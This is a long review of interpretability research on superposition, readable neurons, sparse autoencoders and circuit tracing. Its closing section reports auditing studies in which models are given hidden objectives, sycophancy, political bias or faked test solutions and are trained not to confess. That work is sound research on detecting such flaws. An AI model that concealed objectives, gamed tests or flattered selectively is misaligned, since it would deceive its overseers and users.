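The second step guards against explanations that merely sound right, because a wrong explanation usually leads to wrong predictions. According to *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4's explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, or 1.7%. The variance captured is roughly the square of the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so a neuron needed a correlation above about 0.71 to be counted.

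That standard is demanding. A neuron might fire equally strongly at "cat" and "car" and stay silent at eight other words. If GPT-4 labels it a cat neuron, its predictions are right for nine of the ten words, but the correlation is only 0.67 and the explanation captures 44% of the variance, so the neuron fails. If GPT-4 labels it a cat-and-car neuron, the correlation is 1 and the neuron passes, although it has two meanings. The test therefore measured whether GPT-4 could predict a neuron's activity from a short description, not whether the neuron has a single meaning.

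A neuron with a clear meaning could also fail, because GPT-4 might describe it badly, or describe it well and then misjudge how strongly it fires at each word. The 1.7% is best read as the share that one automatic method could explain in 2023. A better method might have explained a much larger share.

Human raters also had difficulty understanding neurons. In Anthropic's 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity*, a person scored neurons in a small one-layer language model from 0 to 14 for interpretability. The median neuron scored 0, which according to Cammarata means the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

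### Cammarata's second look

On 15 October 2026 Cammarata, by then at Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 26,000-word essay that he calls a working hypothesis. In it, he argues that researchers, including himself, had misread the evidence for superposition.

Cammarata's main example is the neuron 4e:55. He had seen its grid of cat and car images hundreds of times before he asked what one thing they might all show. He says it took him about five seconds to see that it was a V shape. A cat's face comes to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. The V shape also explains responses that "cats and cars" doesn't. According to press accounts of the essay, the neuron fires for fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. It does not fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, the Hindustan Times reports, and round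 shapes inhibit it. Cammarata adds that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects, and that as far as he knows nobody had noticed them.

He also withdraws his claim about the circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into dog neurons. He now says that no later neuron recovers the car from that combination, as one should if the network had stored it there. This was the only such circuit that he and Olah showed, and he knows of no other published example. The retraction weakens the case that InceptionV1 used superposition, but it doesn't affect the toy model results, which show only what small networks do under chosen conditions.

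Researchers had found almost nothing they could interpret in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata attributes this mainly to the network's design and partly to weak tools. He retrained the network with newer design changes that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the retrained network's last layer are easy to interpret.

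He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, which tests superposition's prediction that smaller versions pack more unrelated things into each neuron. He says their neurons covered broader concepts instead. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, and a larger one separate neurons for particular kinds. This is stronger evidence than the V shape, because the two explanations predicted different results. But it comes from an image classifier, and superposition is most useful when features are rare. A language model has to handle an enormous number of rare facts and names, so its neurons are more likely to be shared by unrelated features.

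Cammarata proposes recursive generalization instead of superposition, and compares it to a tree branch growing smaller branches. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it combined unrelated things. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 in its original form and followed the least readable neurons he could find, which spread into neighbouring concepts in the same way.

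Some neurons look mixed only because the tools are poor. One neuron related to the Titanic seemed to have unrelated functions. Often it was detecting that "boat" was about to come next, which the tool missed because it analyzed only earlier words. Another neuron, in an advanced language model, fired mostly on "pr" but also on Base64 strings (data encoded as letters and digits) and some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too.

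He re-examined GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 experiment, with modern AI tools and estimated that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model, preliminary audits suggested that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. He says he found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

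### Why 1.7% and 90% are not comparable

| | 2023 experiment | 2026, GPT-2 XL | 2026, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Neuron pole |
| Number examined | 307,200 | 500 | Preliminary audits |
| Criterion | A short description predicts over half the variance | One main meaning | One main job, often with related offshoots |
| Share that qualified | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

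Chance explains hardly any of the difference for GPT-2 XL. If 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons qualify, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval for the whole model is about 66% to 74%. Cammarata counted about 350 qualifying neurons in the sample, whereas only eight or nine would be expected if 1.7% of the model's neurons met the new criterion.

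The margin accounts only for chance in which neurons were sampled. It doesn't account for mistakes in judging what a neuron means, and a larger sample wouldn't correct them. For example, if the judges wrongly accepted one in five of the mixed neurons and made no mistakes in the other direction, the true share would be 62.5%, which is outside the margin.

The first two columns concern the same model, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a different criterion or both. The published figures don't show how much each contributed. Researchers could find out by running the 2023 simulation test on the new descriptions of those 500 neurons. If half of the neurons passed, most of the gain would come from better tools, whereas if only 3% passed, most of it would come from an easier criterion.

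The third column also uses a different model and counts poles instead of neurons. A neuron with a different clear meaning at each pole counts as two successes, though anyone who expected one meaning per neuron would call it polysemantic. If 90% of poles had a clear meaning, independently of each other, both poles would be clear in only 81% of neurons.

Results also depend on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. The Titanic neuron's strongest activations are about the Titanic, but weaker ones also involve other voyages and steam engines, so researchers who look only at the strongest find one meaning instead of several related ones. Cammarata acknowledges this in a footnote, where he calls any single score a broad guide that people shouldn't rely on too heavily. He included one because early readers of the essay felt lost without a rough number.

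The 90% figure from 2026 has some value, but it can't be compared with the 1.7% from 2023 to measure progress, because the definition of an understood neuron changed between them. Treating the two figures as a trend would wrongly suggest that the field is almost finished.

### Objections and a revision

Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected the reactions, quotes an observer who noticed that much of the excitement came from people at OpenAI who don't work on interpretability, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, were calling the essay "fine". This account of Gao's view is second-hand, but it fits his stated standards. He wants explanations that can replace parts of a model without harming its performance, and a list of readable neurons doesn't provide those.

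According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda found the work somewhat interesting but didn't think it changed the overall outlook for the field much. He made the most specific complaint, which was that the essay was too loose about what counts as a single meaning and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him.

One of Cammarata's own examples is a neuron that tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain works out better than the expensive alternative. That might be one concept, or several that happen to fit into one sentence. With enough ingenuity, people can find a phrase to cover almost any list. Cammarata says in the essay that polysemanticity is often more a claim about the observer than about the neuron. But if every mixed neuron can count as one that nobody has understood yet, no neuron could be evidence against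 his view.

This objection doesn't apply to a label that predicts cases its author hadn't seen when choosing it. "V shape" does reasonably well by this test, since it covers pool tables as well as cats and rules out round-faced dogs. But someone would have to check thousands of ordinary neurons this way before the results could support a figure like 90%.

The essay responds to the charge of looseness by arguing that the exact threshold matters little. Cammarata would treat a neuron that means two or three related things as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, and he thinks why they share a neuron matters more than how many there are. This is fair for a researcher following a circuit, because three related meanings are still manageable, but it's less reassuring for an auditor. A related meaning that the neuron rarely fires for could be the one that matters, and a label based on the main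 meaning would leave it out.

Other critics doubted the result's value even if it was correct. Jacob Hilton, who gave his 0.01% estimate in response to the essay, also said that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Steven Boykey Sidley, a visiting professor at Rhodes University in South Africa, pointed out that the findings had not been peer reviewed. Mowshowitz called the essay good work that is in some ways overstated, and noted that the 1.7% and 90% figures were not directly comparable.

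Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the new version makes clear that 4e:55 does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape. This narrows the disagreement, because both sides now accept what the neuron fires for. The label is still incomplete, because later neurons might use 4e:55 as evidence of a cat in some pictures and of a car in others, and researchers couldn't tell which just from knowing that it responds to V shapes. They would also have to study the neuron's effect on later neurons.

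### Stricter tests in November 2026

The technical paper that Cammarata had promised appeared on 10 November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, with Cammarata as a co-author, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token passes through only a few of the many blocks of neurons. The 90% figure came from a different model, so the paper does not check it directly. But it replaces the question of whether a neuron has one meaning with three questions that are easier to test.

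The first is whether weak activations matter. For each token, the researchers kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen blocks and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. This gives some support for judging neurons by their strong activations. But an average can hide rare failures. If the loss rose from 2 to 12 on one token in 10,000, the average would rise by 0.001, too little to notice.

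Next, the researchers examined how many different functions each neuron has. They traced which earlier neurons made it fire and which later ones used its output, then grouped firings that worked in the same way into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that far outweighed the others. This partly answers Nanda, because it groups firings by their role in the network, whereas the essay relied more on whether a person could find a phrase that covered them. The researchers also acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

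The last test is the most similar to the 2023 experiment. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and a second model used each description to distinguish passages that make the neuron fire from random text, with 95% accuracy. At that accuracy, most of the passages it flagged would be wrong if the neuron rarely fires. If a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000 and the model is wrong 5% of the time in both directions, it would flag about 51 of those 1,000 passages, and at most one would be right. Random text is also an easy comparison. A description as vague as "American geography" would be enough to separate passages about Colorado from nearly all random text, even though it doesn't specify what the neuron detects.

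In a harder version, the model had to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, which made the language model worse, and then substituted the simulated activations for the real ones. This undid 73% of the repairable damage, the nearest anyone in this dispute has come to Gao's standard. But the test replaced only one neuron at a time, and the errors could add up or compound if researchers replaced thousands at once. Using the descriptions, a model also wrote new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is hard to do with a vague description.

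Two weeks later, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, provided some independent support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. A neuron's effect on the rest of the model is its activation multiplied by one fixed list of numbers, so the effect is always in the same direction or the exact opposite one. They examined what this effect adds to the model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

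A neuron's effect on the output can be easier to understand than the inputs that activate it. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active in two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels. In both cases it pushes the output toward "John", first for the program John the Ripper and then for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron fires didn't mention John.

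The 1% is a share of sampled cases, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning. Shone and Dunlap also used the Jacobian lens to interpret each neuron's contribution, and contributions that don't correspond to any word would be harder to detect that way. Still, the result is evidence against the strong form of superposition, in which neurons routinely carry several unrelated features, and it comes from a different company, model and method.

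Readable neurons are not necessarily the best tool for a practical task. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat searches for keywords or similar passages, but they usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Unlike the classifiers, the neurons need no training or labels, so a researcher can use them before anyone has collected examples of what they want to detect.

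In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) repeated Goodfire's first test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons had to stay on at each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, as Goodfire's account would suggest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Even with a perfect label on every neuron, someone tracing how the largest model chose a single word would have about twenty times as many labels to take into account.

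## The rise and partial retreat of sparse autoencoders

The field spent about three years trying to replace neurons with features, mainly by using sparse autoencoders, before some researchers returned to neurons in 2026. Anthropic demonstrated the method on a tiny language model in October 2023 and applied it to a commercial one less than eight months later. Ten months after that, a Google DeepMind team that had helped develop the method made it a lower priority.

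### How a sparse autoencoder works

A layer with 512 neurons outputs 512 numbers. If the layer represents thousands of features, as the superposition hypothesis suggests, countless combinations of features could have produced the same 512 numbers. Working out which combination did is feasible only if few features are active at once, and a sparse autoencoder builds in that assumption.

Given a layer's activations x, the autoencoder computes a strength fᵢ for each feature on its list, then rebuilds the activations from those strengths:

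fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

x′ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here eᵢ is a list of weights for detecting feature i, dᵢ is the feature's direction, and bᵢ and c are constants. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the average, over a large amount of text, of

‖x − x′‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, which pushes most strengths to zero. The researcher chooses λ to set the weight of this penalty. Multiplying each strength by the length of its direction, ‖dᵢ‖, prevents training from avoiding the penalty by pairing tiny strengths with very long directions.

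The sparsity penalty also distorts the results. Suppose one feature, with a direction of length 1, is present at strength a. The loss (a − f)² + λf is smallest when f = a − λ/2, so the autoencoder underestimates the feature's strength by λ/2, or misses the feature entirely if its strength is below λ/2.

A worse distortion affects features that overlap in meaning. Suppose a model has perpendicular directions for "animal" and "dog", and both have strength 1 whenever the text mentions a dog. Two entries add 2λ to the training penalty for each mention. A single entry pointing halfway between the two directions rebuilds the same activations with a strength of √2, and adds only about 1.4λ. Training therefore tends to produce a "dog" entry that includes the animal part, and an "animal" entry that stays at zero for dogs. Researchers call this feature absorption, and it means that someone who monitored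 only the "animal" entry would miss the mentions of dogs.

### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's researchers had hoped to avoid the problem by designing models without superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that they gave up because neurons were still polysemantic even in models they had trained with only one neuron active at a time, which rules out superposition.

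A small calculation shows how training can produce a neuron that responds to more than one feature. Suppose a neuron can only be on or off, and each text contains one of four equally common features, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires for one feature, the model predicts the next word perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three words, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always guesses between two words, which lowers the loss to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the mixed neuron.

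So Bricken and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained autoencoders on its activations. The model had a single layer of 512 neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The autoencoders were trained on 8 billion sets of activations and had between 512 and 131,072 features. The team focused on an autoencoder with 4,096 features and argued that the typical feature was interpretable. Some features corresponded to Arabic script or DNA sequences. But the team also looked for a simple metric to judge whether an autoencoder was working, and found nothing satisfactory.

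Other groups soon produced variants. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists seven further designs from 2024, six of which appeared within about three months.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic's customers were using. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a time, and these accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

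Some of these features were surprisingly abstract. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the autoencoder had learned only from text. Others responded both to code with security holes and to discussions of them. Amodei recalls that when Anthropic turned up the bridge feature in a version of the model, it mentioned the bridge even in unrelated conversations. This is good evidence that the feature affected the model's behaviour and wasn't just a pattern in the data.

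The evidence was weaker for the full set of features. Templeton and colleagues first supported their case with four features they had chosen for their straightforward meanings, and used another Claude model to rate how well each description fitted the text that activated the feature. Such examples show that interpretable features exist, but not how much of the model they cover. The team also found features related to deception and flattery, but warned against reading too much into them, since a model can represent the concept of lying without lying itself.

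### How many features researchers had found

If Amodei's figures are right, researchers had found roughly 3% of the model's features, or 30 million out of a billion.

Even this estimate is probably too high. Templeton and colleagues report that about 65% of the entries in their longest list were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves about 11.7 million working features, or 1.2% of a billion. A few of the dead entries may represent very rare concepts. For example, a feature that fires once in 100 million tokens would have about a 90% chance of looking dead in this sample. But researchers could hardly claim to have found a feature they had never seen active.

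The number of working features also grew more slowly than the list. When the list grew fourfold, from 1 million to 4 million entries, working features rose from about 1.0 million to 2.7 million. A further eightfold increase in the list raised them to 11.7 million. If that trend continued, a list would need nearly 20 billion entries to contain a billion working features. This estimate is extrapolated from three autoencoders, and Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead entries.

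Amodei's figure of a billion features was for a small model, so the true share for Claude 3 Sonnet could be even lower. The share may also have no definite value. When researchers train a larger sparse autoencoder on the same model, one feature often splits into several narrower ones, as "dog" might split into breeds. A percentage of features found makes sense only if the model has a fixed set of features, which nobody has shown.

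### Tracing a single answer

In March 2025 Anthropic's team moved on from listing features to tracing how they influence one another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a relative of the sparse autoencoder called the cross-layer transcoder. While an autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activations, a transcoder predicts the output of a layer's neurons from their input, so researchers can use it in place of the neurons. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of all the later ones, which makes the resulting circuits much simpler.

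When the researchers replaced all the neurons in an 18-layer test model with transcoder features, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of test prompts, which excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or that were easy for it. To study one prompt, they therefore make the output match exactly by adding back whatever the transcoder missed as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also hold fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves from one word to another, so their diagrams show what information moved but not why.

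One feature's influence on another is the first feature's strength multiplied by the weight connecting them, and a feature's total input is the sum of the influences on it. Even a short prompt can involve millions of these connections. A program removes the least important parts, cutting the number of features and other nodes about tenfold while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain. A person then has to work out what the features mean, group those with similar roles, and test the resulting explanation by altering the model.

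If each prompt took three hours of work and a quarter of prompts gave satisfying insight, each satisfying answer took about 12 hours. Anthropic points out that modern models reason over thousands of words. If the work grew in proportion to length, tracing 5,000 words would take a hundred times as long as tracing 50, or about two months of full-time work for one attempt. The work could easily grow faster than that, because each new word can interact with all the earlier ones.

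Researchers did learn things this way that they could not have learned from the model's answers alone. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" became active before the model had written any of the second line, which then ended in "rabbit". Suppressing or replacing these features changed the ending accordingly. The model had therefore planned its rhyme, although the team found such planned words in only about half of the poems it examined.

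The transcoder may also replace a chain of steps with a single jump, because a cross-layer feature can write directly to much later layers and training penalizes every active feature. It would then give the right answer by a route that the model doesn't use, which is another reason for caution about circuits found in this way. Experiments that alter the model can expose such mistakes, but some results are bound to agree with the circuit diagram because of how the researchers make the alteration. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mainly on changes in the model's final output.

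Circuit tracing spread even faster than sparse autoencoders had. Two months after the papers came out, Anthropic (2025) released the tools for anyone to use on open models. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced a video tutorial hosted by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire.

### Readable features in random networks

By then, other researchers had begun to publish less encouraging results about the features themselves. In a preprint from January 2025, now titled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on networks that had learned nothing. They took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made copies with random weights. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the originals and the copies, and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder.

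A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether the words highlighted in a passage had activated that feature. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. When the researchers fed in random noise instead of words, the scores dropped almost to chance, which shows that the test can produce low scores.

A random network can have readable features because much of the structure comes from the text. The network starts from the same numbers every time it receives the word "cat", and its random layers may preserve enough of the difference between "cat" and other words for an autoencoder to pick it out. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few words. In the trained network, features in later layers were less tied to particular words, which is consistent with their representing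 more abstract ideas. The experiment shows that a good average score is not evidence that an autoencoder has found anything real in a trained model, although it may have.

Bricken and colleagues had run a similar check on their one-layer model in 2023, and the scores did differ between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues also saw a gap in their smallest models, but it narrowed as the models grew. The original check was sound, but its result didn't hold for the larger models that people most wanted to understand.

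Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out that average scores can also mislead because they count rare and common features equally. If 99,000 of 100,000 features each detected one rare pair of words and no one could interpret the other 1,000, the list would score 99%, even if those 1,000 made up almost all the features active on an ordinary sentence.

### Comparisons with simple probes

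Anthropic's 2023 paper suggested that good features would let people monitor a network for something specific. Researchers could already do that with little compute by training a probe on labelled examples. In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on the front page. Most of their results come from Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models.

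The researchers picked the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a simple classifier on them. They compared it with five standard classifiers that used the model's raw activations. To imitate a practitioner's choice, they picked whichever method did best on one set of examples and scored it on another. They tested whether adding the autoencoder method to the options improved the final score.

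With plenty of data, the autoencoder was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including it made the average score slightly worse. The researchers then tried conditions in which they expected a short list of meaningful features to help, including very few examples, very uneven classes and wrong labels. The autoencoder still gave no meaningful advantage on average.

A feature that seemed to detect the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English sentences, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It scored only 0.64 on French translations because it never responded to the French phrase. By contrast, the features that Templeton and colleagues highlighted in Claude 3 Sonnet often worked across languages. The difference may come from the models or their autoencoders, but it could also arise because Templeton and colleagues highlighted successes, while the "living room" feature came from a study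 that checked a whole set of tasks.

Kantamneni and colleagues also re-examined an earlier positive result. In October 2024, Anthropic researchers had reported that classifiers built from autoencoder features slightly outperformed ordinary probes on one dataset. Those classifiers used each feature's highest value across the whole text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token in their main experiments. When they switched to the highest value, the share of datasets on which the autoencoder won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But when they also gave the ordinary probes a good way to use the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent wins had come from comparison with a weak baseline.

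The team had been more hopeful a few months earlier. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the new results as "substantially more negative" than those in the team's previous post. The newer designs from 2024 did slightly better on average, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

These comparisons favour probes in one respect, because they don't test the main attraction of an autoencoder, which is that, unlike a probe, it might find something nobody thought to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues saw a hint of this in a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One autoencoder feature repeatedly conflicted with the labels, many of which turned out to be wrong. An ordinary probe also led them to suspect mislabelling, but the feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

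### DeepMind's change of course

In March 2025, the same month that Anthropic introduced circuit tracing, Smith and colleagues on DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results. They had trained probes to detect harmful requests, then tested the probes on new kinds of request, including unfamiliar jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) and harmless requests that looked dangerous. The team expected features to do well because a classifier based on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training examples.

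Instead, an ordinary probe did better, scoring 0.999 on the new requests. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training examples well. About 20 features together could, but they did noticeably worse than the probe on the new requests. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half of that gap.

The team also trained ordinary probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. This lowered the score by less than 0.003 on familiar requests, but by 0.04 to 0.05 on new ones. The autoencoder had evidently discarded information that was useful for probing.

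The features did help with one job, finding a flaw in the training data. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by looking for question marks. The researchers corrected this before the comparison, so the ordinary probes benefited from a discovery made with the autoencoder.

Smith and colleagues concluded that sparse autoencoders were still useful for exploring a puzzling model or dataset but unlikely to transform the field. They planned to spend more time on other subjects, such as the differences between two versions of a model. Their evidence isn't entirely independent of the 113-task study, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. But Rajamanoharan had also been lead author on two of the new autoencoder designs, so he had no obvious reason to want the method to fail.

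The team based its decision on a principle as much as on the numbers. It reasoned that if autoencoders would eventually help with ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. In late 2025 DeepMind applied the same reasoning to its interpretability work more generally and called the approach pragmatic interpretability.

People who still hold the larger aim can question that principle. An autoencoder that has found 1% of a model's features will fail on most tasks that depend on the other 99%, even if it is a step in the right direction. Smith and colleagues were no longer sure that even a perfect autoencoder would beat an ordinary probe on new requests, since "harmful" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. Lindsey and colleagues would judge a method mainly by what it discovers, as people judge a microscope. Gao would judge an explanation by how well it can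 stand in for the model.

These replies explain why the negative results don't refute the larger aim, but they offer less reason to think sparse autoencoders are the way to achieve it. A method that is 1% of the way to success and a method that will never succeed could both fail DeepMind's test, so a supporter needs some other sign of progress. Lower reconstruction error is not enough, because the designs that achieved it barely improved performance on the practical tasks.

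### From claim to test

The time between a claim and its first serious test depended on what people were claiming.

| Claim | Made | First serious test | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in a one-layer model reflect what it learned | October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues' own random network, October 2023 | None |
| The method finds learned features in large models | May 2024 | Heap and colleagues, January 2025 | 8 months |
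| Features are useful for monitoring a model | October 2023 | Kantamneni and colleagues, February 2025 | 16 months |
| Feature classifiers slightly beat probes | October 2024 | Kantamneni and colleagues, February 2025 | 4 months |

These intervals depend on which study counts as the first serious test of usefulness. A few narrower comparisons appeared in 2024, including one from September that found sparse autoencoder features worse than neurons at separating facts about geography. Counting that one would shorten the 16-month interval to 11 months.

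Part of the delay was practical. Outsiders couldn't repeat the work on Claude 3 Sonnet, because Anthropic doesn't release the model, and both probe comparisons used autoencoders for Gemma that DeepMind released in 2024. But the ideas needed for the experiments were all available in 2023. Probes were already standard, and Bricken and colleagues had already thought of the random network. Researchers seem to have preferred improving the autoencoders to checking whether they were useful, perhaps because reconstruction error gave them a number to improve.

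One case can't establish a typical interval, especially one that stands out because so many people adopted the method and then doubted it. But it shows that the field can scale up an experiment far faster than it can learn how useful the results are. The largest set of features grew 256-fold between October 2023 and May 2024, and a broad test of their usefulness came nine months later.

The neuron research of 2026 suggests that this gap may be shrinking. Cammarata's essay appeared in October, and Shone and Dunlap tested readable neurons against trained classifiers before the end of the year. It helped that they already knew from experience with autoencoders which comparison to make.

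## Tests on planted flaws and use in checks of released models

A developer about to release a model usually has no labelled examples of the fault it fears most, and may not know what that fault would look like. The comparisons with probes therefore did not test what many researchers most want from interpretability, which is the ability to find problems that nobody has described in advance. To test this, researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask someone else to find it. Developers have also begun to use the tools on new models before release, when no one knows what flaws, if any, the models have.

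### The auditing game of 2025

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported a contest of this kind. They trained a model to do whatever it predicted would score highly with reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, reports that three of them found the hidden objective.

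The three winning teams had the model's weights and training data, whereas the fourth could only prompt the model. The winners used sparse autoencoders, but they also tried unusual prompts and searched the training data, so the result doesn't show how much interpretability added. It is also weak evidence that access matters, because if access had made no difference, there would still have been a one-in-four chance that the losing team was the one without it.

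Researchers can't repeat such a game with people who already know the answer, so later studies replaced the human teams with AI agents, which start each run with no memory of earlier ones.

### Fifty-six models with planted flaws

Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 kinds of flaw in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One version gives Anthropic's researchers nothing but positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. Another slightly favors Russia's interests when it discusses policy. A third, given an impossible programming task, writes the expected test answers into the program and presents it as a solution.

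The researchers planted each flaw in two ways, by training the model on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They also used two methods to train the model not to confess. The milder method used examples of not confessing, and the tougher one also penalised confessions. The combinations of flaws and methods produced 56 models.

An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its flaw. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool. With ordinary chat alone, it found the flaw in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using any information from inside the flawed model. In this tool, a helper model wrote many fragments of text for the flawed model to continue outside the usual chat format, where it may reveal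 things that it hides when answering as an assistant. Marks and colleagues used a simpler version of this method in 2025.

The agent also tried five internal tools, including sparse autoencoders. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had planted and hidden the flaw.

| Flaw planted with | Training against confession | Average change in success from internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Up 6.7 points |
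| Conversations | Milder | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Tougher | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Tougher | Down 3.8 points |

A tool can lower the agent's success rate by producing false leads. One internal tool pushed the model's activations in a direction associated with honest answers. The altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

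In some cases the internal tools helped a lot. Using ordinary chat, the agent discovered one model's hostility to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because it could use features for AI governance and criticism of government to choose its questions. But it succeeded in 15 with either of two prompting tools. No internal tool helped it find the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. The agent found that by having the model write the user's side of a conversation, because the model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic.

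The agent also failed to use some helpful evidence. In a model that faked its programming solutions, the autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the faking. A more capable agent might have made better use of the clue, so these figures probably understate how much the tools could help.

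They may overstate it in another way. A tool's output can lead an agent to ask better questions, and the answers may reveal something that good questioning would have revealed without the tool. *Pando* (2026) controls for this by giving every method the same ten questions and answers from each model, which has been trained to follow a hidden decision rule. Some of the models explain their decisions truthfully, some misleadingly and some not at all. When the explanations were truthful, prompting did at least as well as every internal method. Internal access helped only when the tool isolated the features that the decision depended on.

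### Activation oracles

One of the internal tools in *AuditBench* was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each oracle from a copy of the model it would examine. A researcher records an activation v while that model processes some text, then gives the oracle a placeholder word followed by a question, such as whether the text is positive. When the oracle reaches the placeholder, the program adds v to the oracle's own activation h, after rescaling v to the same size:

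h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The oracle then answers in ordinary words. It was trained on about a million examples with known answers. Some concerned the instructions a model had received, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In many, the task was to supply the words just before or after those whose activations the oracle was given.

The researchers tried the oracles on 20 models trained to play Taboo, a game in which the player hints at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word only 21% of the time, but the best earlier interpretability method did so only 4% of the time. The oracles matched or beat the best prompting method on two of three kinds of secret. This is some of the better evidence that reading a model's activations can reveal things that questioning it doesn't.

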